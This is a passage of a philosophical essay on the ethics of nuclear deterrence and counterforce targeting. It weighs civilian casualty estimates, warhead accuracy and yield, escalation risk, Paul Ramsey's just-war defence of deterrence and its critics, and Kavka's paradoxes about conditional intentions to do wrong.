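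That is a loose inference, because Soviet warheads were generally larger than American ones and, as the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out, likely to kill more people even when people were not the target. A Soviet attack on London is therefore a poor guide to a NATO attack on Poland. Kenny did not rely much on the exact figure, however. He asked his readers to suppose, for the sake of argument, that "even 20m" people died, and to consider whether anything could outweigh those deaths.

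Kenny objected to using the Second World War as the measure of how many deaths are acceptable. Hitler's armies, police and gaolers caused most of the deaths in that war. The Allies were right to fight him, but that does not entitle anyone to kill as many people as he did. Some of the deaths the Allies caused were also unjustified, and counting Hamburg, Dresden and Hiroshima towards an acceptable total would make wrongs a standard for judging future acts.

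Kenny also asked how bad the alternative would be for those living under it. The people of Warsaw already lived under the kind of rule the West would suffer if it gave in to Soviet blackmail. He doubted that, even in the worst days of martial law, the Polish people wanted the West to end their agony with a nuclear strike on the centre of their capital. If conquest is less bad than a nuclear explosion for the people who undergo it, it is hard to see how preventing conquest could justify millions of civilian deaths.

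The strength of this argument depends on who the conqueror is. Soviet rule in Poland in the early 1980s was oppressive, but it was not a campaign of extermination. A government facing an enemy that planned to murder a whole people would be trying to prevent a far greater evil, so even a very large number of unintended deaths might not be excessive. Kenny's comparison is a strong objection to a plan to fight the Soviet Union of his time over who would govern western Europe, but it does not set a limit for every war.

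### Accuracy and yield

The estimates from the 1970s are for weapons that were large partly because they were inaccurate. Sagan (2023), in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that better weapons have changed the moral position. He compares the Polaris A-1, a missile that American submarines carried in 1960, with the B61-12, a bomb that the United States now deploys on its strategic bombers and on NATO aircraft. The Polaris warhead had a yield of 600 kilotons, equivalent to 600,000 tons of TNT, and half of all shots would have missed by more than 5,900 feet. Crews can set the B61-12 to roughly 0.3 kilotons, about 2 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, and half of these bombs should land within 100 feet of the target. Sagan calls the Polaris A-1 an indiscriminate weapon and thinks the B61-12 would cause far less collateral damage.

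The difference in blast is easy to work out. The energy of an explosion spreads through a volume, and volume grows with the cube of distance, so the radius at which blast reaches a given strength grows only with the cube root of the yield:

- Ratio of yields: 600 ÷ 0.3 = 2,000
- Ratio of blast radii: the cube root of 2,000, or about 12.6
- Ratio of areas: 12.6 squared, or about 159

If people lived evenly spread around the target, the Polaris warhead would expose about 159 times as many of them to blast of a given strength as a weapon with one two-thousandth of its yield. That ratio is much smaller than the difference in yield, but using the smaller weapon could still reduce deaths from 300,000 to about 2,000.

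Accuracy makes the small yield useful. A missile silo is a concrete shaft built to survive all but very strong blast, so a less accurate warhead needs a higher yield to destroy it. By the same cube-root rule, halving the typical miss distance cuts the yield needed to an eighth, and reducing the distance tenfold cuts it to a thousandth.

Accurate warheads also reduce the number of explosions needed to destroy a target. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 policy brief by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, estimates that one American submarine warhead's chance of destroying a hardened silo has risen from about 9 per cent in 1985 to about 90 per cent today. If each warhead's success is independent of the others, a planner in 1985 would have needed about twenty-five warheads for a 90 per cent chance.

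The cube-root rule covers blast, but heat, fire and fallout scale differently. Using many small weapons can also cancel the benefit of their lower yields. The Office of Technology Assessment compared a single one-megaton weapon over Leningrad with ten weapons of 40 kilotons each. The ten have a combined yield only 40 per cent as large, but by the cube-root rule they would blast about 17 per cent more ground if their effects did not overlap. A plan to destroy the enemy missiles hidden on trucks around a city by scattering small warheads over every district might therefore spare very few people.

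Fallout can be reduced even more than blast damage, because a weapon that explodes high enough to keep its fireball off the ground draws up little soil. Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, say that accurate delivery allows attacks on nuclear forces that would produce almost no fallout and so kill far fewer people. This would remove the main cause of death in the 1979 counterforce estimates. An airburst is less useful against a command bunker deep under rock, which a planner may be able to destroy only with an explosion at or below the surface.

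### Due care and conventional weapons

If a conventional bomb would destroy the target, due care rules out even a small nuclear weapon, because the attackers would have no excuse for the extra deaths it would cause. Sagan and the arms-control analyst Jeffrey Lewis turned this into a rule for planners called the *nuclear necessity principle*. Under this rule, the military should not plan to use a nuclear weapon on any target that conventional weapons could effectively destroy, and it should plan to use the lowest yield possible on the few targets that remain.

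Lieber and Press think conventional weapons are inadequate against an enemy's nuclear forces. The most powerful conventional weapons have a yield of three to five tons of TNT, while the smallest American nuclear weapon has a yield of about 300 tons. By the same cube-root rule, the nuclear weapon's destructive radius is about four to four and a half times as large. A conventional bomb has to hit a hardened target directly, which jamming, air defences or bad weather may prevent, and a mobile missile may have moved since the attacker last located it. A larger destructive radius leaves a margin for error, which matters to an attacker who must destroy every weapon.

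Walzer's demand that soldiers take risks to spare civilians does not settle this dispute. If planners use conventional bombs on the silos and miss one, its missile may kill people in a city at home, who are as innocent as those living beside the silos. A government might ask a pilot to accept a risk that it can reasonably refuse to impose on them. Yet it cannot treat every small gain in reliability as decisive, or it would always choose the biggest warhead. Much depends on what Sagan and Lewis mean by "effectively", but a difference between 95 and 97 per cent reliability seems too small to justify using a nuclear weapon beside a city.

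Planners have other ways to spare civilians. *Nuclear Weapons and the Just War Tradition*, an article published by the American think tank CSIS, cites a list by Charles Dunlap, a former military lawyer at US Strategic Command, which operates the country's nuclear forces. It includes lower yields, more accurate delivery systems, several small weapons in place of a large one, a different height of burst, and an aim point shifted away from civilians. These measures can bring a strike closer to what due care requires, but the strike may still kill too many people to be proportionate.

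### People outside the war

Fallout from a strike may reach people who belong to neither side. Wind would have carried fallout from many Soviet missile fields into thinly populated areas or into China. The Office of Technology Assessment gave this as a reason why a counterforce attack would kill fewer Soviet than American citizens, but deaths in China would matter just as much morally. The office also expected cancers and genetic damage from such an attack to affect millions of people in the countries under attack and millions more elsewhere over forty years.

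Proportionality requires planners to count these people too. Trumbull, an American government lawyer writing in a personal capacity, doubts that counting them is enough. Most philosophers think a person may not kill an innocent bystander even to save his own life, because the bystander has done nothing to lose her right not to be killed. Trumbull sees no reason why a state should be allowed to do what a person may not. He would allow incidental harm only to civilians who bear some responsibility for the threat, and only in proportion to that responsibility. He would still keep the more permissive legal rule, because he fears that governments would go back to declaring whole populations legitimate targets if the law forbade all incidental killing.

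On this view, hardly any nuclear strike near a town could be right, because the town has children in it. But the view also condemns much else, including the American bombing of the Vemork heavy-water plant, which killed civilians in Norway, an occupied friendly country. If Trumbull is right, that raid was wrong even if it helped to keep an atomic bomb from Hitler, which many people who accept just-war ethics will find hard to believe. Someone who rejects his conclusion can still grant that neutral bystanders have a special complaint, because the war is not being fought to protect them and their own government did not start it.

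Smoke might harm more bystanders than fallout would. If enough smoke from burning cities reached the upper atmosphere, it would block sunlight and ruin harvests in countries far from the fighting. Scientists began to model this effect in the early 1980s, so the 1979 estimates do not include it, and they disagree about how much smoke would rise and how long it would stay up. A few small explosions over remote silos would start fewer fires than attacks on bases in and around cities, so this objection, too, is stronger against some counterforce plans than others.

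### Escalation

All the estimates so far cover only the attack they describe, but a real enemy may shoot back. The most serious objection to low-yield strikes is that their small size does not guarantee a limited war. The US bishops worried that accurate weapons might spare civilians in any single explosion but make escalation more likely, so that many "discriminating" weapons together would kill very large numbers of people. *Nuclear Deterrence* also quotes four former senior American officials, including Robert McNamara, who wrote in 1982 that nobody could be confident that even restrained battlefield use would not lead to more devastating exchanges.

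Kenny thought that this risk made even a perfectly discriminating attack reckless if the enemy could answer with massive retaliation. The first of two replies he examined is that the enemy is responsible for whatever it does next, since a victim has no absolute duty to submit to an attacker merely because resistance may provoke more violence. Kenny accepted that the aggressor bears the main responsibility, but denied that this relieves a government of all responsibility for deaths that it foresaw and brought on its own people by going ahead with the attack.

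The second reply is that massive retaliation is not certain, because neither side would want to lose its cities. Kenny answered that a catastrophe need not be certain to be a good reason for holding back. Deterrence itself depends on the Soviet leaders refraining from attack because of what *might* follow. He also asked why the Soviet leaders would limit their response. If the reason is that they fear an all-out attack on their own population, then the supposedly discriminating strategy relies on a threat that its defenders call immoral.

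According to Scientific American's *Civilian Casualties from Counterforce Attacks*, a large-scale strike on strategic forces would also be hard to distinguish from a deliberate attack on the population, because it would kill so many civilians. The death toll would not show that the attackers intended to kill civilians, but a government that believes its cities are under attack will respond accordingly.

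An example with invented numbers shows how much escalation matters. Suppose a low-yield strike on the silos would kill 2,000 people and have a 1 in 100 chance of starting a wider exchange that kills 20 million. The expected toll from escalation is 200,000, a hundred times that of the strike itself. Using an even smaller warhead would barely change the total. Nobody knows the real probability, which must vary with the enemy and the crisis, but any judgment of proportionality has to include it.

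The same numbers can help assess the fear that governments will be more likely to use nuclear weapons if they have less destructive ones. A larger warhead on the same silos might kill 300,000 people directly. With the same risk of escalation, its expected toll would be about 500,000, compared with about 202,000 for the smaller warhead. If having the smaller weapon made a government more than two and a half times as likely to strike, it would raise the expected number of deaths overall. Sagan leaves open whether accurate low-yield weapons strengthen deterrence, make nuclear use more likely, or do both.

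In their 2016 article, Lieber and Press argue that a leader who is losing a conventional war to a stronger country may expect prison or death, and may use nuclear weapons to force a stalemate. If the United States could destroy those weapons, it might persuade such a leader to accept exile, and could protect itself if persuasion failed. But in their brief for the Belfer Center, they acknowledge that better counterforce weapons may provoke arms races and lead adversaries to deploy their forces in more dangerous ways. A country that fears losing its missiles to a first strike has a reason to keep them ready to fire quickly.

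Sagan describes a 2016 American war game in which Russia had fired one nuclear missile at a NATO airbase in the Baltic states. One group of officials ordered a conventional strike on Russian forces. Another preferred nuclear strikes on military targets in Belarus, which had taken no part in the attack. Sagan thinks the first group chose better, and he seems right on grounds of proportionality and due care. Officials could respond to the attack with conventional weapons, and a nuclear strike would have exposed the people of a third country to harm and been another step towards a larger nuclear war.

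### American guidance on the law of armed conflict

During the Cold War, the US government maintained that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that set out the modern rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution, did not apply to nuclear weapons. The Obama administration's 2013 guidance required all nuclear plans to follow the principles of distinction and proportionality and to seek to minimize collateral damage. It also stated that the United States "will not intentionally target civilian populations or civilian objects." Sagan regards the change since the Cold War as one of the major developments in nuclear ethics.

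Military commanders have described their duties in the same terms. CSIS quotes General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, as saying that the law of war governs nuclear weapons as it governs any other weapon. General John Hyten, who later held the same post, said he was obliged to resist orders to use nuclear weapons unlawfully. The same article cites a government report to Congress stating that American strategy keeps significant counterforce capabilities and does not rely on targeting population centres.

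None of these commitments specifies how many civilian deaths would be excessive. Government policy reserves nuclear weapons for "extreme circumstances" involving the vital interests of the United States, its allies and partners, and the more extreme the circumstances, the more deaths an official can describe as proportionate. The International Court of Justice also did not rule out, in 1996, that a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons if its survival were at stake. As Sagan reads it, the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review kept open a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks that do "strategic-level damage", which many readers took to mean biological or cyber attacks. Sagan would limit nuclear threats to answering nuclear attacks, because conventional weapons could usually destroy the attackers' means of striking again.

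Some American strategists hold that a state whose civilians have been attacked may lawfully attack the enemy's civilians in return, a doctrine known as *belligerent reprisal*. Sagan wants the government to renounce it by name. He points out that when North Vietnam tortured American prisoners, few people argued that the United States should torture North Vietnamese prisoners. The enemy's crime did not make other people of the same nationality fair targets.

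Lieber and Press were among the analysts who had done most to publicize accurate weapons. In *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (April 2023), they urged the United States to reconsider the ban on targeting civilians as it prepared to face both Russia and China. They suggested that rethinking the purposes and planning principles of the nuclear force might avoid the costs and risks of a new arms competition. A government that took this advice could no longer defend the deaths in enemy cities as proportionate side effects, since it would have planned to cause them.

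## May a deterrent rely on the fear of unintended civilian deaths?

A government that obeys the ban on targeting civilians still wants its enemies to fear it. Suppose it plans to strike only silos, bases and headquarters. The enemy's leaders know that these strikes would also kill many people in nearby towns, and this may deter them more than the prospect of losing some missiles. The government benefits from their fear of those deaths even though it does not want the deaths to happen.

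The American Protestant theologian Paul Ramsey thought a government could benefit from the fear of unintended civilian deaths with a clear conscience. In *War and the Christian Conscience* (1961), *The Just War* (1968) and several essays from the years between, he tried to describe a deterrent that would prevent nuclear war without any intention to kill the innocent. His critics replied that he was relying on the deaths he claimed not to intend.

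### Ramsey's case against threatening cities

An article in Providence for the fiftieth anniversary of *The Just War* explains that Ramsey derived the rules of war from the Christian duty to love one's neighbour. That duty may require a Christian to use force to protect a neighbour under attack. The enemy's people are neighbours too, so the Christian must limit that force and may never directly attack noncombatants. Ramsey understood double effect as an account of what love requires in war, and he allowed no exceptions to noncombatant immunity.

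Many people in the debate assumed that a nuclear deterrent had to threaten cities. Some, such as the theologian John Bennett, accepted the existing policy until both sides could disarm. Others concluded that their country should give up its nuclear weapons. Ramsey thought both groups had overlooked counterforce. In June 1962 Robert McNamara, then US defense secretary, announced that American policy would move partly in that direction. Ramsey welcomed the announcement, but few other Christian moralists did, according to the theologian O. M. T. O'Donovan in *Justified war in recent American Theology*. Ramsey held that even a counterforce strike that killed more noncombatants than the Hiroshima bomb would not be wrong in the way that the bombing of Hiroshima was.

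Ramsey's best-known argument against countercity threats is an analogy. He imagined a Labor Day weekend when nobody died on American roads because every driver had found a baby tied to his front bumper. He said this would be no way to regulate traffic even if it worked perfectly, because it makes innocent lives "the direct object of attack" and uses them as a mere means of restraining drivers.

Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, agreed that countercity threats are immoral but thought the analogy misdescribed what is wrong with them. The babies suffer from the moment someone ties them on, as did the civilians whom German officers forced to ride on military trains during the Franco-Prussian War to deter saboteurs. People under a nuclear threat are hostages, but they lead normal lives and most hardly notice the threat. The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm had predicted that living under constant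 threat would turn people into barbarians, but Walzer knew of no evidence for this.

Walzer also objected that nobody on that weekend intends to kill a baby, whereas a countercity deterrent depends on crews who stand ready to kill civilians deliberately. He suggested a closer comparison, in which a state tries to prevent murder by threatening to kill the family and friends of every murderer. Even if the threat worked so well that nobody died, the officials would have committed themselves to murder.

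This is a better picture of a countercity threat. But if any baby's death in a crash would be unintended, the babies on the bumpers in Ramsey's example look more like the people beside a targeted missile base than the people of a targeted city. Ramsey condemned the traffic scheme, yet he defended a deterrent that seems to resemble it.

### A deterrent in four layers

Ramsey's permitted deterrent combined several sources of fear, each of which could add to the others.

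An enemy may hold back for fear of losing its armies and missiles. Ramsey defended the use of tactical nuclear weapons against invading armies, and of larger weapons against nuclear installations, conventional bases and isolated economic targets, provided each strike was proportionate. His case for deterrence depended on some nuclear strikes being just, because otherwise every nuclear threat would be a threat to do wrong.

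Ramsey's central claim was that the prospect of collateral civilian deaths in an all-out counterforce war would be enough to deter an attacker. The government would only be pointing out what even a justly fought nuclear war would do, not threatening to murder anyone.

A missile that can destroy a silo can also destroy a city. Ramsey argued that even if a government sincerely declares that it targets only military forces, an enemy cannot be sure that its own cities would survive "the fury or the fog of war". The strategist Bernard Brodie had similarly written that a government with nuclear weapons does not need to threaten anything, since "their being there is quite enough".

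If all this failed to deter a reckless enemy, Ramsey would have allowed a government to bluff by appearing committed to attacking cities, as long as it was not actually committed.

Ramsey withdrew his support for the bluff in the early 1970s, partly because an enemy would probably discover what the government really intended, and the bluff would then stop working. He also had a moral objection. Even if the president had privately resolved never to fire at cities, he would still need thousands of people in silos, aircraft and submarines to be willing to fire at them, and Ramsey thought it wrong to lead others into a murderous intention. He also came to reject deliberate efforts to keep an enemy guessing about attacks on its population. He could still hold that the weapons themselves leave some uncertainty, whatever a government says about them.

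Ramsey did not think that even a permitted deterrent was a good way to keep the peace. His 1966 article *The Vatican Council on Modern War* discusses a declaration in which the Catholic bishops condemned acts of war "aimed indiscriminately" at destroying whole cities and described deterrence as providing only "peace of a sort". Ramsey agreed with this description, accepting that deterrence could prevent war at one level while aggravating its causes at another, and that only a world authority with real power could replace it. But he distinguished between what is best and what is permitted, and gave deterrence a "minimal morality". He wished the bishops had added that the threatened acts of war should not be indiscriminate.

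### Are the feared deaths part of the means?

The third condition of double effect forbids achieving a good effect by means of a bad one. The good effect of a deterrent is that the enemy does not attack. On Ramsey's account, the enemy holds back partly because a war would kill many of its civilians. If planners count on this, those deaths seem to serve a purpose in the plan, and it becomes hard to call them a mere side effect.

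The English Catholic writer Walter Stein objected in 1965 that planners cannot disown the deaths as an unwanted result of war while wanting the prospect of them for deterrence. Walzer argued that if counterforce warfare killed few or no civilians, it could play no part in Ramsey's strategy. If a city were empty, the strike on the silos would be no weaker, but a threat that relied on collateral deaths would be. Walzer concluded that the word "collateral" had lost much of its meaning, and that anyone who designs such a strategy is responsible for the effects it depends on.

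The political scientist Robert Tucker went further, claiming that collateral deaths could be part of the means even in war. Political Theology's *The Nuclear Revolution and the Bellum Contra Bellum Justum* describes his exchange with Ramsey over the bishops' declaration. Tucker thought the bishops had left a large loophole by condemning only the indiscriminate destruction of cities. Ramsey answered that an attack could, in principle, level a city and kill its inhabitants without violating noncombatant immunity, if the attackers aimed at a legitimate target and the deaths were incidental to destroying it.

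Ramsey objected that Tucker inferred intention from the devastation. Tucker held that attackers must intend whatever they know will happen. He therefore described large numbers of civilian deaths as a direct means of destroying the military target and an indirect means of winning the war. Ramsey replied that just-war writers speak of deaths that an attacker causes indirectly and does not intend at all, not of deaths that are "indirectly intended".

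Ramsey has the better argument about the strike itself, since destroying a town does not help destroy the silo beside it. His argument also does not permit every such strike, because he relied on proportionality to forbid discriminating attacks that would do too much damage. But it does not apply to deterrence, where the prospect of civilian deaths helps produce the result the planners want. Tucker's claim is therefore more plausible about the threat than about the war.

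Ramsey's best reply is that benefiting from the fear of a side effect differs from intending the side effect. The enemy's fear deters an attack in peacetime, while everyone in the towns is still alive. The deaths would come only after deterrence had failed, when they could no longer prevent the attack, and they would not help to destroy the silos. The deaths would therefore never serve the planners' purpose.

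The fear of causing unintended deaths can be used harmlessly. Suppose the police put up signs reminding drivers that there are children in other cars. The signs work by making drivers think that they might kill a child, but the police do not intend any child to die. Parents put the children in the cars for their own reasons, and the police only draw attention to a danger that already exists. In Ramsey's traffic scheme, by contrast, the authorities put babies in danger to frighten drivers. He condemned the scheme even though nobody would set out to kill a baby. To defend his own deterrent, he therefore has to show both that the civilian deaths would be unintended and that planners do not keep civilians in danger for the sake of deterrence.

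One way to test whether planners want civilians to be in danger is to ask what they would do if protecting those civilians weakened deterrence. If the enemy considered moving its missile base from the edge of a city to a desert, planners who merely benefit from the fear of collateral deaths should welcome the move, even though the enemy would then have less to lose in a war. If they instead offered the enemy something to leave the base where it was, they would want the residents to remain in danger. They would be like police officers who opposed child seats because drivers might become careless if children were safer.

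Planners seldom control where an enemy puts its bases, but they choose their own warheads. Suppose they could replace a large, inaccurate warhead with a small, accurate one that would destroy the same silos and kill 2,000 people instead of 300,000. Due care requires them to switch. If they keep the large warhead because the enemy fears it more, the deaths have helped determine their choice of weapon, much as they determined the choice of target for the planner who wanted revenge. These planners have a better motive, since they hope to prevent a war. But they still expose the residents to greater danger in order to use that danger as a deterrent, which is close to what Quinn meant by direct agency.

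They might instead keep the large warheads on display while secretly planning to fire only the small ones. This would spare the civilians if war came, but it would be a bluff, with the same problems that led Ramsey to withdraw his own proposal to bluff.

Ramsey's reply therefore justifies relying on whatever fear remains after planners have taken all due care. More accurate weapons have reduced this fear since the 1960s, at least for isolated targets, and a planner who follows Ramsey's principles has to accept that reduction. Walzer's criticism succeeds against a deterrent designed around collateral deaths but is weaker against one whose planners keep trying to reduce them.

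### Threatening a disproportionate strike

Walzer doubted that the collateral deaths from a proportionate strike would frighten an enemy enough. Suppose that destroying a base could justify at most 50,000 collateral deaths, but the enemy will attack unless it expects five million. To deter this enemy, the government would have to threaten a strike that it would be wrong to carry out.

Ramsey answered that "the threat of something disproportionate is not always a disproportionate threat". Planners weigh the deaths in a strike against the value of the base it targets, but they can weigh a threat against the value of world peace. Walzer allowed that this might be right, but objected that it sets no limit on how many people a government may threaten, as long as their deaths would be collateral.

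A more basic difficulty arises if the enemy attacks anyway. The threat has then failed to keep the peace, so the government must again weigh the strike by what it would achieve, and five million deaths are too many. O'Donovan notes that Ramsey agreed with his Catholic critics that a government may never commit itself to using weapons in a way that would be wrong. Ramsey would therefore have to give up this threat or again rely on a bluff, this time about the size of a counterforce strike.

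Ramsey could narrow the gap by counting more of the good that a strike might do. As O'Donovan describes the dispute, Ramsey counted both the immediate gain of destroying a missile system and the longer-term gain of stopping the enemy before it reached other victims, while Stein and another Catholic critic, Justus George Lawler, tended to weigh the damage from each strike against what that strike achieved by itself. They concluded that no nuclear strike could be proportionate and called for unilateral nuclear disarmament. They were also less inclined than Ramsey to believe that smaller nuclear weapons could be useful in a discriminating war.

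Counting such gains is reasonable. The raid on the heavy-water plant at Vemork mattered almost entirely because it might prevent a bomb, not because it destroyed machinery. But if the wider gains are large enough to justify five million deaths, they justify the strike as well as the threat, and Ramsey does not need a separate standard for threats. If they are not large enough, the separate standard only permits the government to threaten a strike that it must refuse to carry out. Governments at war are also likely to overestimate how many future victims they are saving.

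### How much uncertainty may a government keep?

Ramsey's appeal to uncertainty is most persuasive when a government does everything it can to remove the fear and some still remains. An enemy may believe that official American policy rules out targeting civilians and still wonder whether frightened leaders would follow it after losing a city. The government has not made a hidden threat merely because it cannot eliminate this doubt.

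Walzer compared Ramsey's point to the ambiguity of a rifle, which its owner can use against soldiers or civilians. He accepted that owning a rifle threatens no one in particular, but thought nuclear weapons were different because their makers designed them to kill whole populations and their deterrent value depends on that. He wrote that people are responsible for "the threats they live by", even if they never say them aloud.

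Walzer's account of the weapons' purpose fits the megaton warheads of the Cold War better than the low-yield B61-12, but his point about unspoken threats is harder to dismiss. A government that buys warheads useful only against cities, or keeps plans for destroying cities in reserve, has helped to create the enemy's doubt and is responsible for it. Whether a government's silence is innocent depends on its motive. It may keep its target list secret so that the enemy does not move its weapons, but if it does so to make the enemy fear for its population, it is cultivating the fear that Ramsey eventually said it should not cultivate.

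This uncertainty may also matter more to Ramsey's deterrent than his scheme suggests. McMahan argues that in virtually every realistic case, the possibility of escalation is what makes a threat of limited nuclear use credible. An enemy certain that a war would end after ten small strikes on remote bases might accept losing them. Much of an enemy's fear of the first strikes may therefore be fear of what would follow, including unplanned attacks on cities. A government can honestly try to prevent this escalation, but the better it succeeds, the less of this fear remains to deter the enemy.

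### Miller's diagnosis and O'Brien's looser rule

Richard Miller's *Love, Intention, and Proportion* finds faults in Ramsey's treatment of both intention and proportionality, and traces them to a tension in Ramsey's thought. Ramsey mainly understood just-war ethics in terms of protection, with love imposing strict duties towards the innocent. Miller argues that a less prominent theme of preservation keeps Ramsey from fully following the duty of protection.

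Some of what Ramsey wrote about the bishops' declaration fits this diagnosis. He described deterrence as upholding an interlude of peace granted by God, and said that the people who maintain it are doing God's will. Someone who believes this has a strong reason to look for a deterrent that is both permissible and effective. This belief may explain why he kept adding sources of fear in case the earlier ones were too weak. It does not show that any of his arguments is mistaken, because each has to be judged separately.

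William O'Brien, a professor of government at Georgetown University, was less strict than Ramsey. In *Just-War Doctrine in a Nuclear Context* (1983), he observed that most people regard the Allied war against Hitler as just, despite the area bombing of German cities. He inferred that a war with a strong just cause may still count as just if those fighting it comply with most of the rules but commit some serious violations. In *Noncombatant Immunity and Military Necessity* (1997), Gibbs, an American army chaplain, read O'Brien as treating noncombatant immunity as a relative principle that other considerations can override, in contrast to Ramsey's absolutism. Gibbs sided with Ramsey and concluded that the two positions are incompatible.

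O'Brien's example is not enough to support this reading, because people can believe that the Allies were right to fight Hitler but wrong to burn Hamburg, and planners need to know which acts they may prepare for. If immunity can give way to military necessity, planners no longer need Ramsey's distinctions between intended deaths and side effects, but they do need another way to decide when a countercity attack would be wrong.

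O'Brien was more convincing in his practical claim that a deterrent was unlikely to last unless the government had both the ability and the will to fight the war it threatened. If he was right, a government that relies on doubts about its intentions will eventually face pressure to resolve them, perhaps by making real plans to attack cities.

Walzer thought it more honest to admit that every form of nuclear deterrence rests on immoral threats, though he believed that necessity might excuse them for a time. He compared Ramsey's distinctions to the epicycles that ancient astronomers added to save a failing theory. But Ramsey made these distinctions because he feared that if people came to see permissible forms of deterrence as wicked, they would see no way to avoid wickedness and would stop setting limits on it. Walzer accepted this warning for conventional war but said that Ramsey had found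 no limits that mattered for nuclear war. A duty to frighten the enemy less to spare its civilians would be such a limit, because it would affect which warheads a government builds and where it aims them.

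## Is it wrong to threaten what it would be wrong to do?

Ramsey looked for a way to deter attack by threatening only strikes that a government could rightly carry out. Many defenders of deterrence do not think threats need this limit. They agree that it would be wrong to destroy an enemy's cities, even after losing one's own, but they expect the threat to prevent the attack. If it does, nobody dies and the government never has to do what it threatened. Opponents reply that a government that intends to carry out its threat has already done wrong.

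### The Deontologist's Argument

McMahan calls the opponents' case the *Deontologist's Argument*, after philosophers who hold that acts can be wrong for reasons other than their results. He rejects it, although he also opposes nuclear deterrence. It has three premises:

1. It would be wrong to use nuclear weapons in the ways that a government must threaten if deterrence is to work.
2. It is wrong to intend, even conditionally, to do what it would be wrong to do.
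3. A credible deterrent requires a conditional intention to use nuclear weapons in those ways.

If all three are true, nuclear deterrence is wrong even if it succeeds and nobody ever fires a weapon.

The premise about use covers only the strikes that make an enemy afraid to attack, so it allows that a few others, such as one on a remote base, may be permissible. People dispute whether the deterrent strikes must include attacks on cities, but most philosophers in this part of the debate assume that the deterrent strikes would be wrong for one reason or another.

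In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka calls the premise about intentions the *wrongful-intentions principle*. This principle does not forbid every threat. Walzer quotes with approval Ramsey's view that whatever is wrong to do is wrong to threaten, if to threaten something is to "mean to do" it.

A president *threatens* a nuclear strike if she tells the enemy that she will answer an attack by destroying its cities. She *intends* the strike if she has resolved to respond that way, and is *willing* to carry it out if she has not resolved to but keeps it as a real option. She merely *possesses* the means if she has the weapons but no plans or decisions about using them. She can threaten a strike without intending it, if she is bluffing, or intend one she has never threatened, if she has secretly resolved to retaliate.

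### Why an intention might be wrong

Suppose a man resolves to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again. By luck, the neighbour stays polite. Kavka observes that the man seems as bad, or nearly as bad, as if he had been insulted and carried out his plan. People also think that someone who abandons a plan to do wrong has corrected a fault, which suggests that the fault existed before he did anything.

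In *The Logic of Deterrence*, Kenny argues that a condition makes an intention innocent only if it would also make the act innocent. It would be wrong for an official to intend to imprison a man whatever a court decides, but he may intend to imprison him if the court convicts him, because a conviction would make the imprisonment right. An enemy's attack would not make it right to massacre the enemy's children, so it is wrong to intend to massacre them if the enemy attacks.

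Kenny also cites an argument by the philosopher Barrie Paskins. Looking back, a man may say that planning to beat someone up was less bad than doing it would have been, but he cannot use this comparison while he is deciding what to do. A ban on an act already rules out choosing or planning it, so a separate ban on intending it would add nothing.

McMahan considered two other reasons for condemning such intentions. One is that they make the wrongful act more likely. This is often true, but it makes the wrongness of an intention depend on its effects, which may be very good if it prevents a war. The other is that such intentions corrupt the people who have them. The philosopher Stanley Benn thought that deterrence did violence to the moral natures of those responsible for it. McMahan found it bizarre to object to the policy because of the harm it did to President Reagan or Mrs Thatcher, when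 its main victims would be the people who died if it failed. He concluded that anyone who relies on the principle has to say that the intention is wrong in itself. Someone who intends a massacre has committed himself to it, and only outside events keep him from carrying it out.

### Kavka's paradoxes

Kavka, an American philosopher, accepted these judgements about ordinary intentions but denied that they settle the matter for deterrence. He described a *special deterrent situation*, in which an agent correctly and reasonably believes four things:

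- To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, she will probably have to form a real intention to harm innocent people if it occurs, because the offender would see through a bluff.
- The intention would very likely prevent the offence.
- The possible harms are very large, and weighing them by their probabilities strongly favours forming the intention.
- If the offence happened anyway, she would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out her threat.

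His example is a superpower, N, whose rival has good spies and will attack or blackmail N unless it fears retaliation. If the rival destroyed N in a surprise attack, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people when N had almost nothing left to defend. But if N sincerely intends to retaliate, the rival will probably never attack.

Kavka also assumed that when the stakes are this high, people should perform an act that would prevent a disaster involving grave injustice, as long as it carries at most a small risk that they will go on to do something inherently evil. He included this limit so that people who absolutely forbid certain *acts* could accept the assumption. It follows that N should form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out, which contradicts the wrongful-intentions principle.

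This is because an intention can have what Kavka calls *autonomous effects*, which come from having the intention, whether or not it is acted on. Usually these are trivial, so it makes sense to judge an intention by the act it is likely to lead to. But people form a deterrent intention so that they will never have to act on it. N may have no desire to kill anyone, although it accepts some risk that it will.

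Two further paradoxes follow. A rational and morally good leader of N could not form the intention to retaliate, because she can see that she would have conclusive reasons not to, and she cannot rationally intend to act against them. A vengeful leader could form it, so there may be right actions that good people cannot perform. If the good leader still ought to try, she ought to try to corrupt herself, perhaps through re-education that leaves her caring more about revenge than about innocent lives. A leader who is already vengeful enough might even be wrong to reform. Kavka found these conclusions hard to accept, though he thought the argument for them was strong.

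In a later chapter, Kavka reduces the conflict about intentions to three claims that cannot all be true: retaliation would be wrong, forming the intention to retaliate is permissible, and it is always wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do. He thinks the American Catholic bishops apparently endorsed all three. Kenny rejects the second claim. Kavka limits the third, the wrongful-intentions principle, to exclude special deterrent situations.

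The philosopher David Gauthier, writing about rationality rather than morality, took a different view. He argued that if it is rational to form a deterrent intention, it is also rational to carry it out. Kavka replied with a thought experiment. Someone offers you a million dollars, payable tomorrow morning, if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you very ill for a day. By the afternoon you already have the money, and drinking the toxin would only make you ill. You had an excellent reason to form the intention but have no reason to act on it. This is a good reply to Gauthier because the money does not change the toxin's effects.

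Kavka is less convincing about the philosopher James Sterba's example of a gunman who demands your money and sincerely intends to shoot if you refuse, although he expects you to pay. The gunman's intention is plainly wrong, even though it is conditional and will probably never lead to a shooting. Kavka objects that the gunman is not preventing any injustice. He changes the case so that you stole the money from the gunman, who needs it for an operation to save his child's life, and doubts that the threat would then be wrong. But in this version the gunman threatens you, the thief. To match a threat against cities, he would have to intend to shoot your daughter, and most people would probably still condemn that.

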